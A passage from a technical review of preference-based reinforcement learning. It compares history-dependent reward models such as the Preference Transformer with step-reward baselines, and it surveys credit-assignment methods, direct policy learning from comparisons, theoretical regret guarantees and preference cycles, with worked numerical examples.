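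The LSTM results also count against memory as the main explanation. The LSTM had a memory and used the design that worked best for Early and colleagues, yet it averaged only four points more than step rewards on AntMaze and four points less on manipulation. Its advantage on AntMaze came entirely from one medium maze, where it scored 62.88 against 31.13. It did about as well as step rewards on the other medium maze and worse on both large ones. Perhaps the LSTM couldn't learn to use its memory from so few comparisons. Zhao and colleagues blame the difficulty LSTMs have with events that are far apart.

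Scripted raters provide a more direct test because they add up step rewards, so their preferences don't depend on history. With their answers, the AntMaze averages were about 26 for the step-reward model, 39 for the LSTM and 50 for the Preference Transformer. The transformer led the step-reward model by 24 points, compared with 29 when people gave the answers. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from something other than the raters' sensitivity to history.

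Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer uses history to produce a reward that is easier to learn from. For example, it could reward an ant for being closer to the goal than it was two seconds ago, which would guide the agent long before it reached the goal. Memory would then help the agent learn even if the rater cared only about the ant's current position.

The transformer was also much larger, with about 2.7 million parameters, compared with about 230,000 for the LSTM and 70,000 for the step-reward model. These figures are the parameter counts that Hejna and Sadigh report, minus the policy and value networks that all the methods share. The transformer's training settings also included dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to stop a network from memorising its data. The settings that Kim and colleagues list for the step-reward model include neither. With only 100 comparisons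 to train on, this difference could matter a good deal.

The comparison with step rewards changes memory, step weighting, model size and training settings together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of memory. To do that, researchers would need a transformer of the same size, trained in the same way, that sees only the current step and weights all steps equally.

### Inverse Preference Learning and better-tuned step rewards

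Hejna and Sadigh tested whether a simpler method could do as well on the same human answers. Their method, Inverse Preference Learning, has no separate reward model. It relies on the fact that the Bellman equation can be rearranged to give the reward:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (the average value of the next state).

If Q(s, a) is 5, γ is 0.9 and the next state is worth 4 on average, the implied reward is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. The method puts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts Q to fit the raters' answers. It then updates its estimates of how much each state is worth under a better policy, and repeats.

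Comparisons between equal-length clips don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so Q could grow without limit. The method prevents this by penalising the squares of the implied rewards. Without the penalty, its score on hopper-medium-replay fell from 73.57 to 10.41.

The implied rewards depend only on the current state and action, so Inverse Preference Learning still assumes additive preferences. Hejna and Sadigh also built their own step-reward model, tuned it carefully, and trained it on random stretches of each clip. They ran each method five times and took the other results from Kim and colleagues. Averaging their results for each group of tasks gives the following scores:

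| Tasks | Preference Transformer | Original step rewards | Retuned step rewards | Inverse Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 83.7 | 62.4 | 87.8 | 79.1 |
| Manipulation | 74.7 | 72.8 | 79.7 | 79.3 |

The retuned step rewards beat the Preference Transformer on both groups of tasks. Their score rose from 11.56 to 70.20 on hopper-medium-replay and from 57.75 to 103.0 on hopper-medium-expert. The original gap on locomotion therefore seems to have come more from a weak step-reward model than from the lack of memory. But Hejna and Sadigh didn't retune the transformer, and results on hopper-medium-replay still varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 35). They also left out AntMaze, where the transformer's lead had been largest.

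### Crowd workers instead of experts

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) collected new comparisons from about 100 paid workers with no experience of reinforcement learning or robotics. Each worker received written instructions and five examples with expert explanations. The researchers discarded answers from workers who disagreed too often with a small set of expert answers. In a trial on a driving task, these measures raised agreement with the experts to 98%.

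They then trained a step-reward model and a transformer similar to that of Kim and colleagues, and used each with three algorithms that learn from fixed datasets. Besides AntMaze and locomotion, they included the Adroit tasks, in which a simulated hand handles a pen, a door or a hammer. Each cell shows the average score with step rewards, then with the transformer:

| Algorithm | Locomotion | AntMaze | Adroit |
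|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 73.3, 69.1 | 55.9, 56.1 | 49.3, 54.1 |
| Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) | 50.1, 55.7 | 37.1, 50.1 | 40.2, 42.2 |
| TD3BC | 51.9, 71.8 | 23.8, 25.4 | 1.8, 5.6 |

The transformer did better in eight of the nine cases, though sometimes only slightly. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it captures key events in a way closer to human judgement, but their results with scripted raters give some reason for doubt. On AntMaze with CQL, the transformer led by 13 points when people gave the answers, but by 16 when a program gave them by adding up step rewards.

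The results for TD3BC on locomotion fit their explanation better. The transformer led by 20 points with human answers and trailed by 11 with scripted ones. But each task had only three runs, and when Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *DPR* with the same crowd answers, the transformer led by only 6 points, averaging 51.8 against 45.9 for step rewards.

The largest change since the original study is on AntMaze. The next table includes only IQL results on the four mazes that all three studies used.

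| Study and raters | True task reward | Step rewards | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, authors | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Kim and colleagues, scripted | 58.8 | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| Zhao and colleagues, answers from the original study | 48.8 | 17.3 | 9.4 | 41.1 |
| Yuan and colleagues, crowd | 52.9 | 51.7 | – | 51.1 |
| Yuan and colleagues, scripted | 52.9 | 57.5 | – | 52.7 |

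When Zhao and colleagues used the original answers, they reproduced the transformer's large lead. When they used the crowd's answers, the step-reward model did as well as the transformer and nearly as well as the true task reward. A memoryless reward model can therefore learn these mazes from human comparisons. The studies differ in raters, clips and how they built the step-reward model, so we can't tell which of these differences changed the result.

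The strongest benchmark evidence for the Preference Transformer comes from AntMaze. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) left AntMaze out of their experiments in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* because of what they call a critical bug, which An and colleagues had reported in 2023. It would be worth repeating the Preference Transformer comparison with the bug fixed.

### Newer reward models, with and without memory

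Zhao and colleagues' reward model, PrefMMT, uses one transformer to process the sequence of states and another to process the sequence of actions, both with causal attention. A further layer relates the two, so the model can learn, for example, that a smooth movement matters more when the object is fragile. PrefMMT scores a clip by summing the resulting rewards, with no separate importance weights to leave out later. The agent therefore learns from the same rewards that the researchers fitted to the raters' answers.

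Using 100 human comparisons per task, PrefMMT averaged 56.4 on AntMaze, compared with 41.1 for the Preference Transformer. When Zhao and colleagues removed either the separate processing or the layer that relates states to actions, PrefMMT's average dropped to about 38. All of these models have memory, but so does the LSTM, which averaged 9.4. Memory evidently isn't enough, and how a model processes the sequence can matter more. On four robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, the success rates were 62.3% for the Preference Transformer, 63.3% for step rewards and 73.1% for PrefMMT.

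Zhao and colleagues also checked how well the models predicted human answers on 50 new pairs of clips, for the four tasks on which another reward model had produced a better agent than PrefMMT. PrefMMT's predictions were closer to the human answers on all four tasks, so an agent's score is an unreliable guide to how well its reward model predicts human judgments.

Pang and colleagues improved results without memory. They used a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise from examples and works best on examples like those it trained on. They trained theirs to clean up state–action pairs well when the pairs come from preferred clips and badly when they come from rejected ones. The better it cleans up a pair, the higher that pair's reward. With crowd answers and IQL, this method averaged 78.8 on locomotion, compared with 72.7 for an ordinary step-reward network and 71.5 for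 the transformer. A variant that also takes the preference label as input averaged 79.3. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear why diffusion models work better here.

The studies also disagree about how well the same kind of reward model does on the same task. These are the results for hopper-medium-replay, all with IQL:

| Study | Answers from | Step rewards | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Authors | 12 | 85 |
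| Hejna and Sadigh | Same authors | 70 | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | Same authors | 30 | 69 |
| Rajaram and colleagues | Same authors | – | 74 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Crowd | 87 | 23 |
| Pang and colleagues | Same crowd | 92 | 89 |

Yuan et al. and Pang et al. used the same crowd answers and the same learning algorithm, but their transformers scored 23 and 89, respectively. Differences this large between implementations can easily hide an effect of memory or make it look as if there is one.

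Rajaram and colleagues found similar instability when they reversed some of the raters' answers at random. On this task, the Preference Transformer scored 74 with the original answers, 86 with a tenth of them reversed and 50 with a fifth reversed. The errors are unlikely to have helped, so the rise from 74 to 86 is probably due to chance.

They also compared each reward model's rewards with the task's own rewards, step by step. For the Preference Transformer, the correlation was 0.04 on hopper-medium-replay and −0.09 on hopper-medium-expert, although agents trained on its rewards did well on both. A history-dependent reward can guide an agent well without matching the task reward at each step, so a low correlation doesn't prove that the rewards were wrong. Or the rewards may have mattered less than they seemed to, because algorithms that learn from fixed datasets keep the agent close to the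 behaviour in the data, and half of hopper-medium-expert is expert behaviour.

Researchers still use the Preference Transformer and its successors as standards of comparison. *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for choosing which clips to show raters, uses the same architecture for its own reward model. *PrefMoE* compares its method with ordinary step rewards and with PrefMMT, which it treats as the best existing sequence model. It mainly addresses a different source of error, which is that crowd raters judge by different criteria. If some raters care most about speed and others about stability, their combined answers can seem inconsistent with a step-reward model even when each person's preferences are additive, and memory of the clip wouldn't identify the rater.

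## How can one verdict be divided among the steps of a trajectory?

The Preference Transformer learns how much each step of a clip mattered to the rater, but the agent never receives those weights. Many other methods are meant to divide a verdict among the steps and give the agent the result. Working out which steps led to the verdict is called credit assignment. A good division makes learning faster, but it can reflect the preferences of a rater who cares about history only if a step's share can depend on what came before.

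### Why a late verdict slows learning

Suppose a run lasts ten steps and the agent receives a reward of 1 at the end. Because Q-learning moves each step's estimate towards the next step's, the effect of the reward spreads back only one step per run. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first run raises the last step's estimate to 0.1 and leaves the other nine at 0. The second run raises the ninth step's estimate to 0.01. The first step's estimate doesn't change until the tenth run, when it rises to 0.1¹⁰. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that with methods of this kind, the number of updates needed to correct the estimates grows exponentially with the delay.

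An agent can instead judge an action by the average total of all the runs that include it. This gives the first step credit immediately, but each total also reflects everything else that happened in the run. Arjona-Medina and colleagues give the example of someone who repairs and sells watches and wants to know whether a particular brand is worth repairing. Bad weather sometimes delays delivery and reduces the profit, so the seller needs many sales to see the brand's effect. If the seller learns how much bad weather reduces the profit and attributes that loss to the weather, fewer sales are enough.

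### Paying for changes in the prediction

RUDDER trains an LSTM to predict a run's total after every step. Each step then earns the change in that prediction.

For example, suppose the shelf robot can wrap an item before carrying it through the corridor. Wrapped items always arrive intact, while unwrapped ones break half the time. The rater gives 1 for an intact item on the right shelf and 0 for anything else. At this stage of training, the robot wraps half the items and picks one of the two shelves at random, so its average score is ¾ × ½ = 0.375.

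| Step | First run | Prediction | Reward | Second run | Prediction | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes item from A | 0.375 | 0.375 | Takes item from B | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 2 | Wraps it | 0.5 | 0.125 | Leaves it unwrapped | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 3 | Item survives the corridor | 0.5 | 0 | Item survives the corridor | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Puts it on A | 1 | 0.5 | Puts it on A | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total | | | 1 | | | 0 |

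Wrapping an item immediately earns 0.25 more than leaving it unwrapped, which is how much wrapping raises the average score. The robot doesn't have to average out its later choice of shelf or its luck in the corridor. An unwrapped item that survives adds 0.25 and one that breaks subtracts 0.25, so these rewards average to 0 over many runs. With perfect predictions, the expected reward still to come is always 0, and the agent can compare actions by their average immediate reward.

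The redistribution preserves the optimal policies if the new rewards in every run add up to the run's original total and the agent doesn't discount later rewards. Every policy then has the same expected total as before. If the LSTM's last prediction is 0.9 for a run that scores 1, RUDDER adds the missing 0.1 at the end, so the rewards still add up to 1. Inaccurate predictions therefore slow learning down but don't change which policies are best, although Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that it is difficult to prove the agent will find an optimal policy.

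In the table, putting an item on A gives a reward of 0.5 if the item started at A and −0.5 if it started at B. RUDDER's rewards can therefore depend on history, as long as the LSTM stores where the item started. The robot also needs its own memory, because without it either placement gives an average reward of 0.

A different problem is that the network may predict the total from the final state alone. If that state shows that the item is wrapped, the network may give no credit to the step at which the robot wrapped it. RUDDER avoids this by giving the LSTM the differences between consecutive steps. For Atari games, the LSTM receives the changes in the image along with the current frame.

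On three small tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned significantly faster than every alternative tested. It learned faster than the same algorithm without redistribution in 32 of 52 Atari games and more slowly in the other 20. It improved scores most in games with long delays. In Bowling, it moved the reward from the end of the episode to the movements that steered the ball. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards aren't delayed, that LSTMs have trouble with very long runs, and that redistribution can create spurious rewards.

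Early and colleagues got poor step rewards on the Key task when they rewarded each step by the change in a predicted score. However, they compared those rewards with the task's own, which is a slightly unfair test of redistribution. Picking up the key earns nothing in the task, but it raises the expected total, so a good redistribution should reward it immediately.

### Fitting step rewards that add up

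A more direct approach, which Efroni and colleagues analysed, is to find step rewards whose sum matches each run's score. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) adapt it to long runs in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*. Predicting the rewards of all 1,000 steps in a run for every update takes a lot of computation, so they pick K steps at random (64 by default), add up their predicted rewards and multiply the sum by 1,000/K.

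Sampling also favours even rewards. Suppose a run of four steps scores 1 and K is 2. If each step has a reward of 0.25, any two steps give an estimate of 2 × 0.5 = 1, with no error. If the last step has the whole reward of 1, the estimate is 2 when the sample includes that step and 0 when it doesn't, so the squared error is always 1. For a run of T steps, the average loss is

(score − sum of rewards)² + T² × (variance of the rewards within the run) × (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)).

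The second term penalizes uneven rewards. It disappears when K equals T, which leaves ordinary least squares. When K is 1 and all runs are equally long, each state–action pair receives the average score per step of the runs that contain it.

On simulated walking and running tasks with one score per run, this method generally did better than RUDDER and an existing method that divides the score evenly. It also did better on most tasks than a version without the penalty. But every score was a sum of ordinary step rewards, so an additive model could fit it exactly. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a reward for a whole run is non-Markovian in general, but they assume additivity because it suits totals such as distance covered, time taken or number of products made.

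When the verdict depends on history, rewards fitted under this assumption leave out the history's effect. In the wrapping example, they can favour wrapping, since wrapped items score 0.5 on average and unwrapped ones 0.25, but they can't favour the right shelf. A robot trained on them wraps every item and averages only 0.5, even if it has a memory. With RUDDER's rewards, a robot with memory could average 1.

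### Verdicts on stretches of a run

A rater can also score each stretch of a run separately. Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, call each stretch a bag. They train a transformer to divide a bag's score among its steps so that the shares add up to the whole score. The transformer uses attention in both directions, so a step's share can depend on later steps as well as earlier ones. It also learns to predict the next state, which helps it model how the environment works.

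The table shows average scores on tasks with bags of 100 to 200 steps, where neighbouring bags could overlap or leave gaps of up to 40 steps.

| Task | Even division | Randomised return decomposition | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 369 | 1,324 | 5,168 |
| Hopper | 3,296 | 1,102 | 3,500 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,158 | 4,199 | 10,837 |
| Walker2d | 4,179 | 331 | 5,202 |

In these tests each bag's score was again a sum of ordinary step rewards, so the transformer's lead doesn't show that it handles history-dependent verdicts better. The proof that the division preserves the optimal policies also assumes such a sum. The results do show that how a model divides a score can matter a great deal even when a plain sum is correct.

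In a second paper, *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, the same group (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) replaced the plain sum with a weighted sum of history-dependent rewards, much as the Preference Transformer does. They tested the method on three formulas for the verdict, one of which gives most of the weight to the highest reward. Under a plain sum, a stretch with rewards of 1 and 0 scores 1, less than the 1.2 of a stretch with rewards of 0.6 and 0.6. The peak-weighted formula reverses that ranking, scoring them about 1.9 and 1.2.

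Methods that assume an even sum did much worse under the peak-weighted verdict, while the new model continued to learn. The model's weights stayed close to 1 when the verdict was a plain sum and rose at the steps with the highest rewards when the verdict followed the peak. A learner can therefore discover from scores alone that some moments count for more. However, the verdicts were calculated from step rewards using formulas, so these tests provide more evidence about uneven weighting than about memory, and none about how human raters weight moments.

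### Dividing credit when raters only compare

Comparisons contain less information than scores. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that a standard step-reward model gave nearly the same reward to every step within a clip, although the true rewards varied considerably. Training pushes the totals of two clips apart more weakly as the preferred clip's lead grows. The push is 0.5 when the totals are equal, 0.27 when the preferred clip leads by 1, and 0.05 when it leads by 3. The paper's claim that the push stops once the preferred clip has the higher total is therefore slightly too strong. But because the push is the same on every step, a single comparison can't identify which step mattered.

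Two methods use outside information to decide which steps should get more credit. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) takes it from a world model, a transformer trained to predict the next state from the steps so far. The method treats a step as important if the transformer gives it a high attention weight when making this prediction. It multiplies each step's importance by the clip's predicted return to get a target for that step's reward. Suppose a clip has predicted rewards of 2, 2 and 2, and the importance weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The targets are then 0.6, 1.2 and 4.2, which still add up to 6. Training combines the usual cross-entropy loss with a second loss that pulls the predicted rewards towards these targets.

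On robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, the method's average normalised success rate was 0.66, compared with 0.56 for PEBBLE, the step-reward method it extends. On one task it did better with 20% of the labels wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong. Dividing the return evenly gave results similar to PEBBLE's, which suggests that the importance weights helped. Agents trained on the targets alone, without the preference loss, learned nothing.

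Verma and Metcalf justify the weights by citing evidence that people attend selectively when they judge behaviour. Their experiments can't test this explanation, because a program produced the labels by adding up the rewards of all steps with equal weight. The method must have helped for some other reason, perhaps because steps that affect the future also tend to have unusual rewards. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that the states given high weights by the world model may not be the ones people find important.

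Gao and colleagues' Search-Based Preference Weighting uses an expert demonstration instead. For each step in a clip, it finds the distance d to the most similar step in the demonstration and gives the step a weight proportional to exp(−d/τ), where a larger τ makes the weights more even. With distances of 0, 1 and 2 and τ = 1, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The clip's score in the Bradley–Terry formula is the weighted sum of its rewards, so the most expert-like step receives 67% of the gradient, compared with a third under equal weights.

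With a single demonstration, the method had these average success rates across eight MetaWorld tasks:

| Comparisons | Step rewards | Preference Transformer | Search-Based Preference Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% | 43% | 62% |
| 200 | 42% | 50% | 69% |

The other two methods had no demonstration, so part of the gap may reflect the extra information. The weighting also pushes the most expert-like step in a rejected clip down the hardest, even if that step was the only thing the robot did well. This does no harm if similar steps appear equally often in preferred clips, where the weighting pushes them up.

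Both methods still learn a reward that depends only on the current state and action, so neither can represent the shelf rater's preference. If the expert takes an item from A and returns it to A, the demonstration could even mislead the learner into treating putting an item on A as expert behavior when the item came from B.

### Spreading a score over an answer

In RLHF for language models, the reward model usually scores a complete answer, although the language model generates it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the score among the tokens in proportion to attention weights the reward model has already computed. If an answer scores 4 and its four tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, the tokens receive rewards of 0.4, 2.4, 0.4 and 0.8.

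Chan and colleagues prove that dividing the score by these weights preserves the optimal policies. They treat it as reward shaping, which adds the change in some function of the current state to each reward. But their function depends on how the answer will end, which the current text generally doesn't determine. RUDDER's condition gives a safer argument, because the weights add up to 1 and so leave every answer's total unchanged.

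The table shows the average reward during training on three tasks.

| Task | Whole score at the end | Even shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Single-turn dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

For film reviews, training with attention shares matched the best result of standard training in less than half as many steps. In dialogue, an automated judge preferred answers from the model trained this way 69% of the time. Dividing the reward equally among tokens produced most of the gain in reward on the dialogue task, so receiving rewards earlier may help more there than identifying which tokens mattered.

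Attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the answer's score, and a false sentence in an otherwise good answer gets a positive reward. *SCAR* (2025) calls attention a heuristic proxy for importance and uses Shapley values instead. The Shapley value of a piece of text is the change in score from adding it, averaged over every order in which the pieces could be added, so a harmful piece can have a negative value. *RED* (2024) applies RUDDER's idea to language models and rewards each token with the change in the reward model's score for the text so far. These rewards can also be negative, and the method doesn't require retraining the reward model.

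Allowing negative shares isn't always better. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) divides each reasoning step's score among its tokens according to how strongly each one affects that score. A version that penalised tokens for lowering the score did worse than one that used only the size of the effect. *ARCA* (2026) likewise uses non-negative weights that add up to 1, but derives them from the language model being trained. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) drops the requirement that the shares add up to the original reward. The method then applies more widely but loses the simplest guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

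### Learners that overvalue peaks

Even with correct rewards at every step, a learning algorithm can misjudge whole runs. Veselý, Todorov and colleagues found an example in *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (2026) with eligibility traces, another remedy for late rewards. A trace is a fading record of the states the agent has recently visited, which lets one surprising reward update all their values at once. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how slowly the record fades.

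A small test environment had two paths of ten steps. The steady path gives a reward of 2 at every step. The peak path gives 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the others. With a discount factor of 0.95, the steady path is worth 16.05 and the peak path 12.81. A small neural network learned to estimate these values from 1,000 runs, using stochastic gradient descent, a basic training method that adjusts a network in proportion to its error. When λ was between about 0.15 and 0.5, the network wrongly valued the peak path more highly. This bias disappeared with RMSprop, a training method that rescales updates according to the size of recent ones.

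Veselý and colleagues attribute this to the size of the peak. A reward of 10 causes a large error, and the resulting update changes weights that the network also uses to value other states. They suggest the human peak-end rule could arise similarly.

The details of the experiment suggest a simpler explanation. The researchers multiplied the error at each step by λ raised to a power that grew along the run, instead of keeping a trace. With λ at 0.3, the third step's error counts 9% as much as the first's, the fifth's less than 1%, and the tenth's almost nothing. If the network learned only from the first four steps and valued everything later at 0, the steady path would appear worth 7.4 and the peak path 9.0. With λ at 0, only the first reward would count, and with λ at 1, every step would count equally, so the steady path would win at both extremes. RMSprop would help here too, because it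 enlarges updates that are consistently small. Standard eligibility traces don't ignore later steps like this, so the bias may not appear with them.

On either explanation, the network preferred the path with the lower total although the rewards contained no bias towards peaks. An agent trained on human comparisons might therefore favour peaky runs because of its raters, its reward model or its learning algorithm. Adding up the learned rewards for a steady run and a peaky one would help to identify the cause. If the steady run has the higher total but the agent still values the peaky one more, the learning algorithm is the cause.

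## Can a learner do without step rewards altogether?

A learner can do without step rewards by adjusting its policy directly so that its trajectories win more comparisons. It then doesn't have to assume that a trajectory's value is the sum of rewards for its steps. But it still has to find good behaviour among a huge number of possible trajectories, which can be harder than learning what the rater wants.

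Researchers tried learning without step rewards before deep reward models became common. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag published *Preference-Based Policy Learning* in 2011, and in 2012 Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli described a Bayesian method for learning a policy from comparisons of trajectories.

### Pulling a policy towards preferred clips

A more recent method comes from An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. The method, DPPO, is different from the similarly named direct preference optimization of language models. It has two stages:

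1. A network learns to predict which of two segments a rater prefers. It takes in both segments and gives a probability, without computing a reward for any step. An extra term in the loss pulls the prediction towards 50% when the two segments come from the same run and largely overlap, since a rater could hardly tell them apart.
2. The network labels pairs of segments from a much larger set of recorded behaviour, and the policy trains on these labels.

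To train the policy, DPPO measures its distance d from each segment. At every state in the segment, it compares the action the policy would take with the action in the recording, and then it averages these differences. If d⁺ is the distance from the preferred segment and d⁻ the distance from the other, training raises the score

log [exp(−d⁺) / (exp(−d⁺) + exp(−λd⁻))],

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose d⁺ is 0.5 and d⁻ is 1.5. With λ at 1, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.73, and it stays at 0.73 if the policy drifts away from both segments by the same amount. With λ at 0.5, the fraction falls from 0.56 to 0.44 when both distances grow by 1, so the policy has a reason to stay close to behaviour that people liked.

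DPPO can satisfy the shelf rater's preference only if the policy's input includes where the item came from. The same is true of Contrastive Preference Learning, which uses log-probabilities instead of distances. DPPO also averages over every step, so training moves the policy toward all the actions in a preferred clip.

An and colleagues used 100 to 500 human comparisons per task and trained each policy five times. They tested the Preference Transformer and the true task reward with two learning algorithms each, and the table shows the better of the two averages.

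| Tasks | True task reward | Preference Transformer | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 85.1 | 67.8 | 78.8 |
| Simulated hand with a pen | 52.6 | 48.0 | 75.7 |
| Kitchen tasks in several stages | 54.7 | 44.1 | 51.0 |

On the pen task, DPPO beat even agents that received the true reward. An and colleagues suspect that the other methods have trouble estimating values for a hand with 24 controls. The pen data also include human demonstrations, which should suit a method that stays close to recorded actions.

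These gains are weak evidence that human preferences depend on history. DPPO kept its lead when a program supplied the answers by adding up step rewards, so the lead doesn't depend on raters reacting to the whole clip. The method also converts each predicted probability into a firm label, so a pair predicted at 51% to 49% counts as much as one predicted at 99% to 1%.

### Guarantees when every run has a score

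Theoretical work asks how much a learner loses before it acts well. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they believe was the first learning-regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning, but their method translates comparisons of trajectories into step rewards. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, drop the step rewards. They describe each trajectory by a list of d features, φ(τ), and define its utility as a weighted sum of those features. The learner knows the features but not the weights. The probability that a rater prefers one trajectory to another follows the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to these utilities. (Statisticians call this a generalised linear model, because it passes a weighted sum through a fixed curve.)

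The features can depend on the whole run. In the shelf example, one feature is enough. It equals 1 if the item ends on the shelf it came from and 0 otherwise. For a peak-end rater, two features, the peak and the end, are enough if the learner knows how each moment feels to the rater.

In each round, the learner chooses what to compare much as the later method of Kausik and colleagues does. It fits the weights to all the answers so far and sets aside every policy that another clearly beats. It then runs the pair of remaining policies whose average features differ most in the directions that earlier comparisons tested least.

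Regret here is the average shortfall of the two policies in each pair, summed over T rounds. If the learner knows how the environment responds to actions, its regret grows roughly in proportion to d√T, which is close to the best possible, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of states. If the learner also has to discover how the environment works, the bound gains terms that grow with the number of states, the number of actions and the length of a run.

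The bound gets worse when some runs score far above others. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers a run that is 5 points better 99.3% of the time and one that is 6 points better 99.8% of the time, so it takes many answers to tell those two cases apart.

The most demanding assumption is that someone has already found the right features. A designer who didn't know what mattered could give every possible trajectory its own feature, which would represent any utility. The shelf example would then need only four features, but a run of 20 yes/no choices would need more than a million, making the guarantee useless in practice.

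Chatterji and colleagues use the same kind of features for raters who give each run a single thumbs up or down. Their learner is optimistic, meaning it adds a bonus to a run's estimated score when it has little experience of similar runs. Its regret also grows with the square root of the number of runs.

In theory, learning from comparisons is only a little harder than learning from scores. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, place an interface between the rater and an ordinary learning algorithm. The interface keeps a list of all the reward functions that fit the rater's answers so far. When the algorithm needs the score of a run and the functions on the list give nearly the same one, the interface supplies it without consulting the rater. Otherwise, the rater compares the run with a fixed reference run many times, and the interface calculates the score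 from how often the rater prefers the new run. If that happens 73% of the time, the new run scores 1 point more than the reference.

Wang and colleagues prove that an algorithm using scores estimated from a rater's answers needs no more experience of the environment than it would with true scores, as long as it tolerates small errors in the scores. These scores can be for whole trajectories. The number of questions the rater must answer depends on how complicated the reward function is, not on how many runs the algorithm needs. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and gives the same guarantee for comparisons as for scores at the end of each run.

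Repeating the same comparison many times poses a practical problem. To estimate a 1-point difference to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the interface would need about 2,000 independent answers about the same two runs, but a person who has already answered will probably just repeat the answer. The method also requires the exact curve that links scores to choices. Wang and colleagues prove that if the curve is unknown, the answers may not determine the best policy.

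### Why planning is the hard part

These guarantees cover the number of runs and answers, but not computing time. The dueling method has to search through history-dependent policies, and there are far too many to list. Even with two states, two actions and five steps, the agent can face 682 different histories. A deterministic policy chooses one of the two actions for each history, so there are 2⁶⁸², or about 10²⁰⁵, such policies.

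Pacchiano and colleagues don't need data on every policy, because only a policy that is optimal for some set of weights can be the best one, and d numbers determine the weights. This keeps the number of comparisons manageable, but the learner still has to find those policies.

Ordinary planning avoids such a search by working backwards from the last step. This works because the best way to finish doesn't depend on how the run began. With an arbitrary trajectory utility, the best way to finish can depend on every earlier step, so the planner would have to repeat the calculation for every history.

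No algorithm removes this difficulty in general. Suppose a robot sets 30 switches, one per step, and the rater gives a score of 1 if the settings meet a list of conditions such as "switch 3 is on, switch 8 is off or switch 12 is on". Checking a finished run is quick, but finding one that scores 1 is the Boolean satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no planner can solve every problem of this kind in time polynomial in the number of switches, even if it knows the rater's utility exactly and the robot never makes a mistake. A planner that can only try runs and see their scores may have to try all 2³⁰ (about a billion).

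Chatterji and colleagues found that planning is manageable when the features of a run are sums of the features of its steps. The chance of a thumbs up can still make the best policy depend on history, as in the earlier example of the final gamble, but only through running totals. A planner can therefore track rounded totals instead of whole histories, which keeps the augmented state small.

This method learns more slowly, with regret over N runs that grows as N^(2/3) instead of √N. Leaving out constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000 after a million runs. The learner keeps exploring with a probability that falls slowly, to 10% by the 1,000th run and 1% by the millionth. The proof requires that the agent can explore every direction in feature space.

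### Cycles

So far, every trajectory has had a utility. This doesn't work if people prefer trajectory X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, because the utility of X would have to be greater than itself.

Cycles can appear even when every rater adds up step rewards and never makes a mistake, because comparing policies is different from comparing runs. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, give an example in which one policy earns 1 with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing, while another always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average, but a rater who compares one run of each will prefer the second 90% of the time.

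They then prove that three policies can form a cycle. For example, suppose each of these policies produces one of three totals with equal probability:

| Policy | Possible totals | Average |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| Q | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| R | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, each in five of the nine possible pairings. The rater's preferences between runs are consistent, and all three policies are equally good on average. Xu and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that a policy with a higher average reward than another wins more than half of their comparisons, by a margin that grows with the difference in average reward.

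A cycle can also come from pooling the answers of several people. Suppose a robot can tidy a flat quickly, carefully or quietly, and three residents rank these runs differently:

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Quick | Careful | Quiet |
| Noor | Careful | Quiet | Quick |
| Sam | Quiet | Quick | Careful |

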